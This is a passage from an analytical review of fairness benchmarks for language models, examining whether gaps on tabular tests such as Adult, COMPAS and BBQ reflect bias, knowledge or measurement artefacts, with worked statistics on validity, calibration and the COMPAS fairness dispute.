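Yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Suppose a model correctly gives every man in some occupation a 55% chance of a high income and every woman a 45% chance. If it must always name the more likely answer, it will say "yes" to all the men and "no" to all the women, and a difference of 0.1 becomes a gap of 1. An exaggerated gap is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. But the ordinary classifiers also had to answer yes or no, and they did not exaggerate the gap on Adult. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 labelled far too many men as high earners,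 which correct use of the base rates cannot explain.

### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

Arithmetic shows that knowledge could drive the scores, but whether it does so across many models has to be tested. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a benchmark score describes performance on particular items, but people read it as a measure of a hidden property, or construct, such as reasoning or safety. Psychologists have long framed such questions as ones of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure.

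Researchers cannot observe the construct directly, so they compare scores on different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as its example. If the many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning all measure the same thing, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Scores on these benchmarks should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of a separate ability, which is called discriminant validity. A music test would lack discriminant validity if its questions were so wordy that it ranked children exactly as a reading test does, even if each question looked sensible.

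Many benchmarks are published without a check that they measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the new benchmark with similar ones. When a task requires world knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score. Their advice addresses models that fail because they lack the knowledge. On the Adult dataset, a model can get a lower fairness score because it has the knowledge, so the adjustment would have to raise the scores of models that have it.

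If the Adult task measures fairness, it should have both kinds of validity. Models that look fair on it should also look fair on other bias tests, and its ranking of models should not simply follow or reverse their ranking on general knowledge.

### Desai and colleagues' test of the tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both predictions in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a much wider study that ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks concern capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 concern safety, under seven headings that include bias. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters and included closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored only slightly higher than a middling one. On the other four, the rankings seemed to depend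 on whether models answered in the expected format.

For every pair of benchmarks, they computed Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on the other. If two benchmarks put four models in the same order except that the top two change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. If one order is the exact reverse of the other, ρ is −1.

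To find out whether a benchmark carries the wrong label, they calculated what they call a relabeling statistic:

mean |ρ| with benchmarks of the suspected concept − mean |ρ| with the other benchmarks of its current concept

A positive value means the benchmark's ranking of models is tied more closely to the suspected concept. The absolute-value bars remove the sign of each correlation, so a benchmark that reliably reverses the knowledge ranking counts as closely tied to knowledge. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling whole families of models, because versions of the same model tend to score alike.

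One of the bias benchmarks was DecodingTrust-Fair, the Adult income task from *DecodingTrust*, which they scored by averaging the parity differences for sex and race. Its relabeling statistic from bias to knowledge was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The correlation with the knowledge benchmarks was negative, so models with higher knowledge scores tended to look less fair, which gives the knowledge objection some support. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on real associations between demographic traits and historical inequality will show larger gaps between groups.

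BBQ, the benchmark of short scenarios, has the same problem. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. It should answer that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be sexist, or may just be bad at recognizing when information is missing. BBQ's accuracy score was more closely tied to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, with a statistic of 0.15 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time, gives a similar example. A BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber tests for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who.

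The BBQ result matters more in practice than the Adult one. Desai and colleagues listed which of their benchmarks appeared in eleven model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. The list includes no bias benchmark for the other eight releases, and it does not include DecodingTrust's Adult task. Developers of frontier models have moved on from old census tables, but the test they have moved to may have the same kind of flaw.

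The other bias tests did not agree with one another either. If they measured bias against particular groups, models' sex bias scores on one benchmark should correlate with their sex bias scores on another. But the average correlation between sex and race scores on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Models' scores on BBQ's race questions therefore predict their scores on BBQ's sex questions far better than they predict racial bias scores on any other test.

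Answer format also mattered. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared answer format each raised the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free text that a program matches against a key, and free text that another language model grades), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats (graded by a language model or not), the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, which is negligible. The Adult task requires a "yes" or "no" about a list of fields, so some of its correlation with other tests may come from that format alone.

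### How far the relabeling result can be trusted

The relabeling test does not classify every safety benchmark as a test of capability. Desai and colleagues also applied it to OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. OR-Bench still clearly grouped with the safety benchmarks, with statistics between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three capability concepts they tried. The Adult result was 0.14 both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so it did not come only from old, weak models.

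There are still reasons for caution. The researchers had a hypothesis about BBQ from earlier work, but they tested the Adult task for a link with knowledge because their own table of correlations already showed one. A hypothesis drawn from data will tend to do well on the same data, and the interval from 0.05 to 0.24 does not adjust for this. The statistic is also only a difference between two average correlations, so it does not show how large either one is. A difference of 0.14 could come from correlations of 0.45 with knowledge and 0.31 with bias, or from 0.20 and 0.06, in which case the task would be barely related to either.

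The comparison with bias is also a weak test, because correlations among the bias benchmarks were often near zero or negative. A benchmark with even a moderate link to knowledge could therefore look more like a knowledge test than a bias test. Desai and colleagues don't treat the weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since bias may be several different things. They add that they did not control for general ability, which makes strong models better than weak ones at almost everything. Scores on the Adult task may reflect that general ability and have no special link to knowledge of society.

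Incompetence could produce the same correlation. Models that give everyone the same answer, as several did on German Credit, get perfect parity scores and will probably also fail medical exam questions. A few such models among the smallest would make fairness scores fall as knowledge rises, even if the capable models didn't show this pattern. The split by release date doesn't rule this out, because both halves include models of about a billion parameters or less. Splitting the models by size would be a better check, and anyone could do it, since Desai and colleagues have published their scores.

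The choice of test rows matters too, and Desai and colleagues don't state which of DecodingTrust's sets they used. If base rates differ between men and women in the test rows, more accurate predictions will reflect that difference and widen the parity gap, so we would expect the gap to be linked to knowledge. If base rates are equal, the link would have to come from capable models that apply the population's odds to a sample they don't fit, or from weak models that give everyone the same answer and so show no gap. DecodingTrust reports results by race only for rows with equal base rates. Desai and colleagues scored race as well as sex, which suggests but doesn't establish that they used those rows.

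### The COMPAS dispute over what counts as fair

So far the knowledge objection has applied mostly to demographic parity, and a tester could answer it by switching to a measure that a perfect predictor passes. But no real predictor of reoffending is perfect, and for imperfect ones the choice of measure is itself a value judgment, as the argument over COMPAS showed.

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, both had correct figures but used different measures of fairness. ProPublica objected that the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged as medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Because it was similar for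 both groups, a judge could give the label roughly the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, later one of Desai's co-authors, showed why they could not both be satisfied. The outcome is now a new arrest, so in a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who are arrested again. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed.

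1. The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people.
2. By the definition of PPV, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each one it flags correctly.
3. The false positive rate is the number it wrongly flags divided by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest.

Putting these together gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same PPV and FNR in both, the false positive rates have to differ. The only escape is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each:

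| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 280 |
| Flagged in total (the line above divided by 0.6) | 583 | 467 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 187 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 31.1% |

A designer can equalize the false positive rates instead, but then the groups will differ on another measure. With a PPV of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, the tool would miss 55% of future arrests in the group with the higher base rate and 32.5% in the other. The real base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, close to those in the example.

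Choosing between these tools is a value judgment that mathematics cannot settle. People who care most about defendants detained for crimes they would never have committed will side with ProPublica, while those who care most that a score means the same for every defendant will side with Northpointe. A paper that reports a single gap for a language model on COMPAS takes a side in that dispute, often without mentioning it. A model can look unfair on such a test because it satisfies the other side's definition of fairness.

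The COMPAS label is a less direct measure of what its task is about than the income label in Adult. It records arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. A model that predicts the label perfectly has therefore learned about policing in Broward County as well as crime there. Calling its gap "only knowledge" assumes that the arrest record is a fair account of people's conduct, which is part of what the critics dispute.

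### Tasks in which equal treatment is the mistake

A fair model should treat groups differently on some questions, but parity measures are based on the assumption that it should treat them alike. A doctor estimating the risk of breast cancer should take the patient's sex into account. A member of a persecuted religious minority may have a strong claim to asylum when a neighbour from the majority faith has none.

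Desai and colleagues' collection includes a 2025 benchmark by Angelina Wang and co-workers (a different Wang from *DecodingTrust*'s lead author) that covers cases of this kind, on topics including religion, occupations, law, asylum, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. It scores models on difference awareness, which is whether they treat groups differently where they should, and on contextual awareness, which is whether they do so only where they should. A model that never distinguishes between groups would have a parity gap of zero on Adult but do badly on difference awareness.

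Desai and colleagues classify both scores as "bias", alongside tests that penalize any difference. This may help explain why the bias tests agree so poorly, and it weakens the comparison behind the Adult result, since these are two of the seven other bias scores. According to the paper's list of prompts, the researchers also told the models to ignore all protected characteristics when answering these questions, because using them would be illegal. If they did so throughout, a model that obeyed would have lost marks for difference awareness.

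A good answer to a question from the Adult dataset uses group differences if the question is treated as being about the American economy in 1994, but not if it is treated as a stand-in for a decision about somebody's loan.

### Knowing a difference and acting on it

The best reply to the knowledge view is that knowing men earn more on average is different from holding that average against a particular woman, which may be unfair even when the average is correct. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1978, when it ruled that the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had discriminated by requiring female employees to pay more into the pension fund because women live longer. The court accepted that women live longer on average, but held that the law protects individuals, and many individual women would not outlive the average man.

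On this reply, the model's being well informed does not excuse a gap between groups. In a tabular test, the model makes predictions about individual women rather than estimating women's average income, and GPT-3.5 changed its answers about individuals when Liu and colleagues deleted the sex field. Lending and bail decisions rest mostly on predictions of this kind.

A defender of the knowledge view can reasonably defend parity gaps by answering that the model was asked to guess and nothing depended on the answer, so it was right to use every clue. This argument is much weaker for the opportunity gap, which comes entirely from mistakes. The ordinary classifiers had learned the base rates from the table itself, so they had at least as much information about the incomes in Adult as GPT-5 did, yet their opportunity gap was about a third as large.

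The two sides predict different results for an experiment that neither Wang and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues ran. A tester could give a model the same records twice, asking once for its best estimate of each person's income and once for a loan decision, with the applicant's sex swapped in half of the copies. A model that has learned about the pay gap but doesn't use it in lending decisions would change its income estimates when the stated sex changed, but not its loan decisions. The standard Adult test, which collects only the estimates, would mark that model as biased.

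## The view that tabular tests count only where a model scores records

A lender might write out each applicant's record, give it to a language model and rank the applicants by the answers. A fairness test on the lender's own records would then directly measure the task the model is used for, predicting from records, rather than a proxy for it. On the third view, a gap on a tabular task is good evidence of unfairness only in settings like this. The same gap would be weak evidence about how the model answers medical questions or edits essays.

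This view avoids much of the argument over whether a model's output reflects bias or knowledge. If a model scores women too low, women lose loans whether it absorbed a stereotype or learned old wage statistics. Because the scores affect lending, a defender of the model also can't reply that its guesses had no consequences.

However, the view justifies only tests on the records that the model will score. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit describe other people, in other places and years. Applying a result from them to a lender in 2026 requires an assumption about external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, times and tasks.

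### Housing records with case notes

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) write in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* that social services are increasingly considering language models for prediction, and their own study comes close to such a use. They worked with a nonprofit whose outreach workers visit people living on the streets, and used the records of 471 clients whom the workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021, on four levels: still on the streets, in another temporary placement such as a hospital, in a shelter or transitional housing, or in permanent supportive housing.

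Each record listed the client's race, gender and age range, and details such as whether the client had applied for housing, refused services or held important documents. Some prompts also included a language model's summary of the outreach workers' notes. The researchers compared two Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters, to a random forest trained on the table alone.

With four outcomes, the equal opportunity difference needs adapting. For each housing level c and group g, Lee and colleagues calculated

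|P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, A = g) − P(Ŷ = c | Y = c)|

This measure compares how often the model correctly predicts level c for people in one group who reached it with how often it does so for everyone who reached it. The gap tends to be smaller than the gap between two groups, because the overall rate includes each group's own members.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
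| Llama 17B, zero-shot | 33.1% | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| The same, with the most predictive field emphasised | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

The model with the smallest mean deviation did slightly worse than random guessing among four answers, so a useless classifier can look "fair" on real records too. But note summaries reduced the fine-tuned model's mean deviation from 0.071 to 0.021 with little loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the summaries can make predictions fairer.

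That may be right, but the test set held only 15% of the clients, or about 70 people, and men outnumbered women by roughly four to one. About 14 women were therefore spread over four housing levels, and a different answer for one or two of them could change a rate greatly. The jump from 0.097 to 0.470 when the prompt stressed the client's best housing before 2019 could come from a handful of people. Even the fine-tuned model's lead over the random forest amounts to about six clients.

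Even in a larger sample, the outcome would record where people were placed, which depends on landlords and agencies as well as on the clients. Lee and colleagues point to a long history of racial discrimination in housing. A model could predict these placements perfectly and still carry that discrimination forward. Whether a low prediction hurts a client also depends on whether the nonprofit's staff use it to offer extra help or to deny a scarce bed. The study cannot show which would happen, because it used past records and no client's housing depended on the model.

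### Language models as risk scorers

Lenders and agencies often want a probability more than a yes or no. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced a software package called folktexts to test whether language models can supply one. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten fields in the 2018 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year on a large sample. Ding and colleagues had designed this task to replace Adult. Cruz and colleagues ran 17 models on 160,000 people and trained ordinary classifiers on another 1.5 million for comparison.

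Their main concern was calibration. A score is calibrated if, among all the people who receive the score r, a share r truly have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

To measure departures from this, they sorted people into ten bands by score. In each band, they took the absolute difference between the average score and the true share of high earners. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by the number of people in it, to get the expected calibration error. A band with an average score of 0.90 where only 70% of people are high earners has an error of 0.20.

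The researchers asked for the score in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice question, where the score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "above $50,000" divided by its total probability for the two answers. They averaged this score over both orders of the answers because models tend to favour an option for its position. The second was a plain request for a number between 0 and 1.

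The results differed between base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The table gives the calibration error for some of these models.

| Model | Multiple choice, base | Multiple choice, tuned | Number, base | Number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
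| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.24 | – | 0.05 |

On multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning made calibration worse in six of the eight pairs of models. Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while tuned models gave many people scores close to 0 or 1, even when the record left the answer very uncertain. Asking for a number instead improved calibration in eight of the nine tuned models. It nearly eliminated the miscalibration in GPT-4o mini, but Llama 3 70B hardly improved. The best ordinary classifier had a calibration error of 0.00.

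Despite poor calibration, both versions of Llama 3 70B gave a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner 86% of the time. Scores that are too extreme for everyone could therefore still work for a lender that accepts the hundred highest, but not for one that accepts every score above 0.8.

Both lenders have a problem if the errors differ by group. The tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, and the difference for the tuned Yi 34B was 0.13. With a cut-off of 0.5, an Asian applicant might pass with 0.60 while an equally promising Black applicant failed with 0.43. Cruz and colleagues chose these two models as the worst cases. Other models showed much smaller differences, and some base models gave Black people scores that were too high. Results for a base model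 are therefore a poor guide to other models and to its own tuned version, which a lender would probably use.

The study is also relevant to ordinary fairness tests, which mostly require a yes-or-no answer. Instruction tuning may cause some of a model's gap on such a test by pushing uncertain cases to one side. A lender that asks the model for a number might not see the same gap.

### Other thresholds, states and years

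The census task uses the same $50,000 income threshold as Adult. Ding and colleagues found that in 1994 this income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Adult's label therefore identifies people who were unusually well paid, a small minority among women and Black people, and few lending decisions depend on exactly that distinction.

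Ding and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by rebuilding Adult from the original survey data, which give each person's actual income. Their version has 49,531 people and closely matches the old table. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to around $70,000 and trained a new classifier for each threshold. Accuracy and the gaps between groups both changed substantially.

Ding and colleagues also tried three standard ways of reducing the gaps: transforming the data before training, adding a fairness constraint during training, and adjusting each group's cut-off afterwards. Removing a gap reduced accuracy much more with an income threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than with one near $50,000. Somebody who had only tried a fix on Adult would probably underestimate how much accuracy it would lose in decisions about people on ordinary incomes. At high thresholds, there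 were so few high earners that the uncertainty in the opportunity gap made it hard to compare the fixes.

The results also varied by state in the newer census data. Transforming the data cut the parity gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A classifier adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state often failed to satisfy it when tested in the other 49.

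Time mattered less over the four years tested. A classifier trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but its parity gap barely moved. This is the study's best evidence for relying on old data, but the Adult survey is three decades old. Between 1994 and 2018, the share of people in the income task who earned more than $50,000 rose from about 24% to 37%. The gap between how often a standard classifier recognised white and Black high earners was 11.5 percentage points on the 1994 data and 14.8 on the 2018 data.

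All of these experiments used ordinary classifiers, and some of the variation arose because the classifier was trained on a different state's records each time. A zero-shot language model learns nothing from those records, so that source of variation disappears. But the people it scores would still differ from state to state, and the gaps depend on who they are. None of these studies repeated the state comparison with a language model.

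### What the COMPAS table leaves out

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that COMPAS is a poor test of risk assessment even for courts, so a court considering a language model for that purpose would have reason not to rely on it. Some of their objections concern the outcome column, which reflects uneven policing and counts arrests for two years, including those after the original case has closed. A judge deciding whether to detain somebody before trial needs to know the risk during the period before trial. The column also counts new arrests of any kind, whereas US courts accept few reasons for such detention, chiefly the risk of flight and of violent crime.

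Another problem is that people in jail have little chance of being arrested again, so the table can show the outcome of release only for defendants who were free. Researchers call this selective labels. If judges detained Black and white defendants by different standards, the released defendants in the two groups would differ in ways that the table does not record.

ProPublica meant to include two years of follow-up, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters mistakenly applied the cut-off only to people with no new arrest. Suppose the county assessed 100 people too late for a full two years of data, and the police arrested 30 of them again before the data ended. The table would keep those 30 and drop the other 70. Its rearrest rate of about 45% is therefore too high. The mistake should distort accuracy and parity more than it distorts measures calculated separately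 for people with and without a new arrest, such as the opportunity gap.

The other columns have problems too. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, on what three earlier arrests meant there. They were a bad sign for a white man, but for a Black man they suggested only that he had been living in the city, because the police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. The same number in a column can therefore carry different information about different groups. A model trained on local records might learn this, but a zero-shot model has to guess how the local police behave.

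Bao and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the third view's premise that scoring the records is the job itself. In most places, a judge sees the risk score and then decides. Many judges ignore the recommendations, and some studies suggest that they depart from them more often for Black defendants. Kentucky, by contrast, releases some low-risk defendants automatically. The meaning of "high-risk" also varies, with the predicted chance of a new arrest ranging from 10% to 42% across tools. A loan officer who can overrule a score would raise the same problem. A test on the right records can show whether the scores are fair, but the fairness of the decisions also depends on the people who use the scores.

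### Tables the model already knows

A model may have seen the people in Adult during training, but a lender's applicants are new to it. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised more of Adult than its first rows. They also measured how familiarity with a dataset affects accuracy. They gave both models 20 solved rows and presented each table in four formats. The first was the original. The second changed a few digits that did not matter to the task. The third renamed the fields and recoded their values without changing the meaning, so "BMI" became "Body mass index". The fourth removed the field names and put all the numbers on a common scale.

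They used five well-known datasets and five newer or less accessible ones, including a 2022 version of the census income task. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5, then GPT-4.

| Format | Adult | Census income, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78%, 81% | 78%, 78% |
| Digits changed | 78%, 81% | 77%, 78% |
| Fields renamed | 75%, 79% | 77%, 77% |
| Names removed | 70%, 63% | 59%, 57% |

Bordt and colleagues report that small format changes lowered scores by an average of six percentage points on the memorised tables and made no difference on the new ones. The size of the drop varied widely. Between the original and renamed formats, GPT-4's score fell 16 points on a table of Titanic passengers and 9 on a table of wines, but only 2 on Adult, where GPT-3.5's fell 3. Changing digits had no effect on Adult, so the models were probably relying more on its familiar layout than on memory of individuals.

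Removing the field names reduced accuracy far more, on old and new tables alike. Both models evidently relied on knowing what words like "occupation" mean, and they would apply the same sort of knowledge to a lender's records. Inflated accuracy on Adult is therefore a fairly small worry. The effect on fairness is unknown, because Bordt and colleagues measured only accuracy. A tester could easily measure it by renaming the fields and checking whether the gap between men and women changes.

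Newer models also show traces of familiarity. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* describes two multiple-choice tests, each with five options. In one, the model had to fill in hidden fields, and in the other it had to tell the real row from four altered copies. The researchers favoured rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. All six open models in their final list, from Mistral 7B to Llama 70B, did significantly better than chance on Adult, even though none of those that took the recall tests could reproduce its rows. The signal was generally stronger in larger models.

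A model can beat chance on some of Adult's fields without having seen the table, for example by knowing that husbands are men. Beating chance still has some meaning, because the models failed to do so on several other old public tables. The researchers did not test COMPAS or German Credit, or measure how much familiarity changes a model's predictions. Checks for contamination are still uncommon. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* examined five papers that rely on public tables and found that none had made one.

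Private records largely avoid the problem. One of Bordt and colleagues' tables, from the credit-scoring company FICO, is available only after registration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce its column names but showed no sign of having memorised its rows.

### Balanced test sets and ordinary classifiers

An organisation with enough labelled records to test a language model can usually train an ordinary classifier on them instead. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares the two options. It tests eight traditional methods for reducing bias, each applied to four kinds of classifier, against eight methods for language models, all of which choose or relabel 16 solved examples in the prompt. Some of the language-model methods draw the examples evenly from both groups, some draw them only from the disadvantaged group, and the most elaborate search for a set that makes the model both accurate and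 fair.

They ran everything on six tasks, pairing three tables with two protected attributes each. The credit table here describes 30,000 credit-card customers and is not German Credit. The language model was GPT-4o-mini. These are the average opportunity gaps after each set of fixes:

| Task | Traditional methods | Language-model methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 | 0.070 |
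| COMPAS, sex | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.095 | 0.491 |
| Credit cards, sex | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Credit cards, age | 0.020 | 0.073 |

The traditional methods did better on every task, and their average gap was 60% smaller. Much of that lead comes from race on COMPAS, and without it their gap would be about 35% smaller. On Adult, the two sets of methods nearly tied on this measure. The traditional methods were also 11% more accurate on average, in relative terms. When the researchers repeated the Adult tests with GPT-5 and three other strong models, the traditional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and accuracy.

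Earlier studies had reported more encouraging results for language models, and the researchers suspected this was because their test sets were balanced by group and outcome. They tested GPT-4o-mini on Adult twice, once with 512 balanced rows and once with 512 rows drawn at random. Averaged over the eight methods, the parity gap was 138% larger on the random rows, the opportunity gap was 50% larger, and the average odds difference (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates) was 36% larger.

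The difference in base rates explains at least part of this for parity, since even a perfect predictor would show a parity gap on the natural rows. The balanced figure better indicates whether a model makes more mistakes about one group, but the natural figure is closer to the difference in approval rates that a lender would see.

The increase in the opportunity gap is harder to explain, because changing the number of high earners in the test should not affect it much. For sex, the gap barely changed, from 0.086 on balanced rows to 0.080 on random ones. For race, it rose from 0.076 to 0.162. But 512 random rows from Adult contain only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so chance alone can produce large gaps. In the paper's main comparison, which used a much larger test set in natural proportions, the same eight methods had an average opportunity gap by race of 0.070, so the increase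 is probably noise. Balanced test sets make language models look fairer on parity, but the evidence that they hide unequal treatment of equally qualified people is weak.

If ordinary classifiers are both fairer and more accurate, the best reasons to score records with a language model instead are a shortage of labelled records and useful text, such as outreach workers' notes, that a table cannot hold. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* reports that its method, which trains a small fair classifier on a language model's predictions, beat classifiers trained directly on the table when there were few labelled examples. The case for using a language model is therefore strongest when data are scarce, which is also when its fairness is hardest to measure.

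### What the same-use claim needs

A tester who claims that a result will hold in practice needs recent records from the place where the model will work, with outcomes that match the decision. Ding and colleagues' results show why the place and the threshold matter, and COMPAS shows how flawed recorded outcomes can be. The main test should keep the groups and outcomes in their natural proportions. A balanced sample is useful as a second test because it includes a larger number of qualified people from small groups, which makes the estimate of the opportunity gap steadier.

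The tester also has to use the deployed model and prompt, including any solved examples, the answer format and the cut-off. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* recommends recalibrating a language model's raw predictions on labelled examples from the task, because those predictions can change with the prompt's wording and may reflect a different population. If the lender does this, the test should cover the recalibrated scores.

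Any fix also needs to be tested on new records. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tried four ways of making predictions more equal. In one, a language model rewrote the fairness instruction 100 times, and the researchers picked the best prompts partly by their parity on the test set itself. A prompt chosen this way will tend to look somewhat fairer on those people than on new applicants. The researchers also warn that a model that is fair in the usual sense for language tasks, such as avoiding stereotypes, can still make unequal predictions from tables, so a good score on BBQ cannot replace a local test.

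All of this takes more people than many organisations have. Suppose that a model recognises about 70% of the qualified people in each of two groups. With n qualified people per group, the 95% margin of error on the opportunity gap is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

Reducing the margin to 0.10 requires about 160 qualified people in each group. If one woman in ten qualifies, that means testing about 1,600 women, but the housing nonprofit's records covered fewer than 100.

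## Whether models that look fair on short tests are fair in realistic tasks

A company choosing between two language models might pick the one with the smaller gap on a fairness test. That choice relies on the ranking claim, that models rank in the same order on the test as in real use. Checking the claim requires scoring several models on both the test and a realistic task, then comparing the two rankings.

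No study seems to have tested whether fairness scores on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit predict fairness in realistic tasks. *CEB* (2024), a collection of 11,004 fairness test items, comes closest. It tested six models on rows from Adult and from the table of credit-card customers, and also had them continue texts and reply in conversations. The main text doesn't compare the tabular scores with the others, but the models ranked differently even between the two writing tasks. Llama 2 13B had the lowest score of the six for gender stereotypes when it continued a text (9.0 on a scale from 0 to 100) and the highest when it replied in conversation (16.1). Each of those scores is based on only 100 prompts.

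Most evidence on the ranking claim therefore concerns short text tests, in which a model completes a phrase or picks an answer. How far this evidence applies to tabular tests depends on the task being predicted. A short test about gender and jobs has more in common with a story about a nurse than a census row from Adult does. If the short test can't predict which model writes the least stereotyped stories, a gap on Adult probably can't either. The text results matter much less for a lender that scores records, because that task is closer to Adult than to the text tests.

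### Short prompts against stories, personas and language exercises

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard short test with three longer writing tasks. The short test came from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. The model reads a fragment such as "accountant is", and the tester separately adds up the probabilities the model gives to male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and to female ones. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations, 20 with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female workers.

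The longer tasks were to write a simple paragraph for someone learning English, a persona (a profile of an imaginary customer, used by product designers), and a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation. The researchers repeated each request at least 30 times per occupation and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

They scored every task in three ways. For each occupation, let m and f be the shares of male and female texts, and let s and a be the shares that fit the occupation's stereotype and go against it. In the short test, these are probabilities instead of shares. Averaged over the occupations,

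neutrality = mean of |m − f|

skew = mean of (m − f)

stereotype = mean of (s − a)

Suppose one model makes 90% of carpenters men and 90% of nurses women. It scores 0.8 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype, where lower is fairer. Another model makes everybody a man and scores 1, 1 and 0 on the same measures. The first looks fairer on neutrality and skew, and the second on stereotype, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the task stays the same.

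The study covered three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. The providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not give access to next-word probabilities, so only the other seven models have scores on the short test. The table gives the rank correlation between the short test and each longer task across those seven models.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
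| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues also checked whether the model that looked least biased on the short test was the least biased on the longer task. Among all seven models, it was not in any of the nine comparisons. Picking at random would succeed about once in seven tries, so no successes in nine is compatible with chance. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the short test picked the right model in three of nine comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

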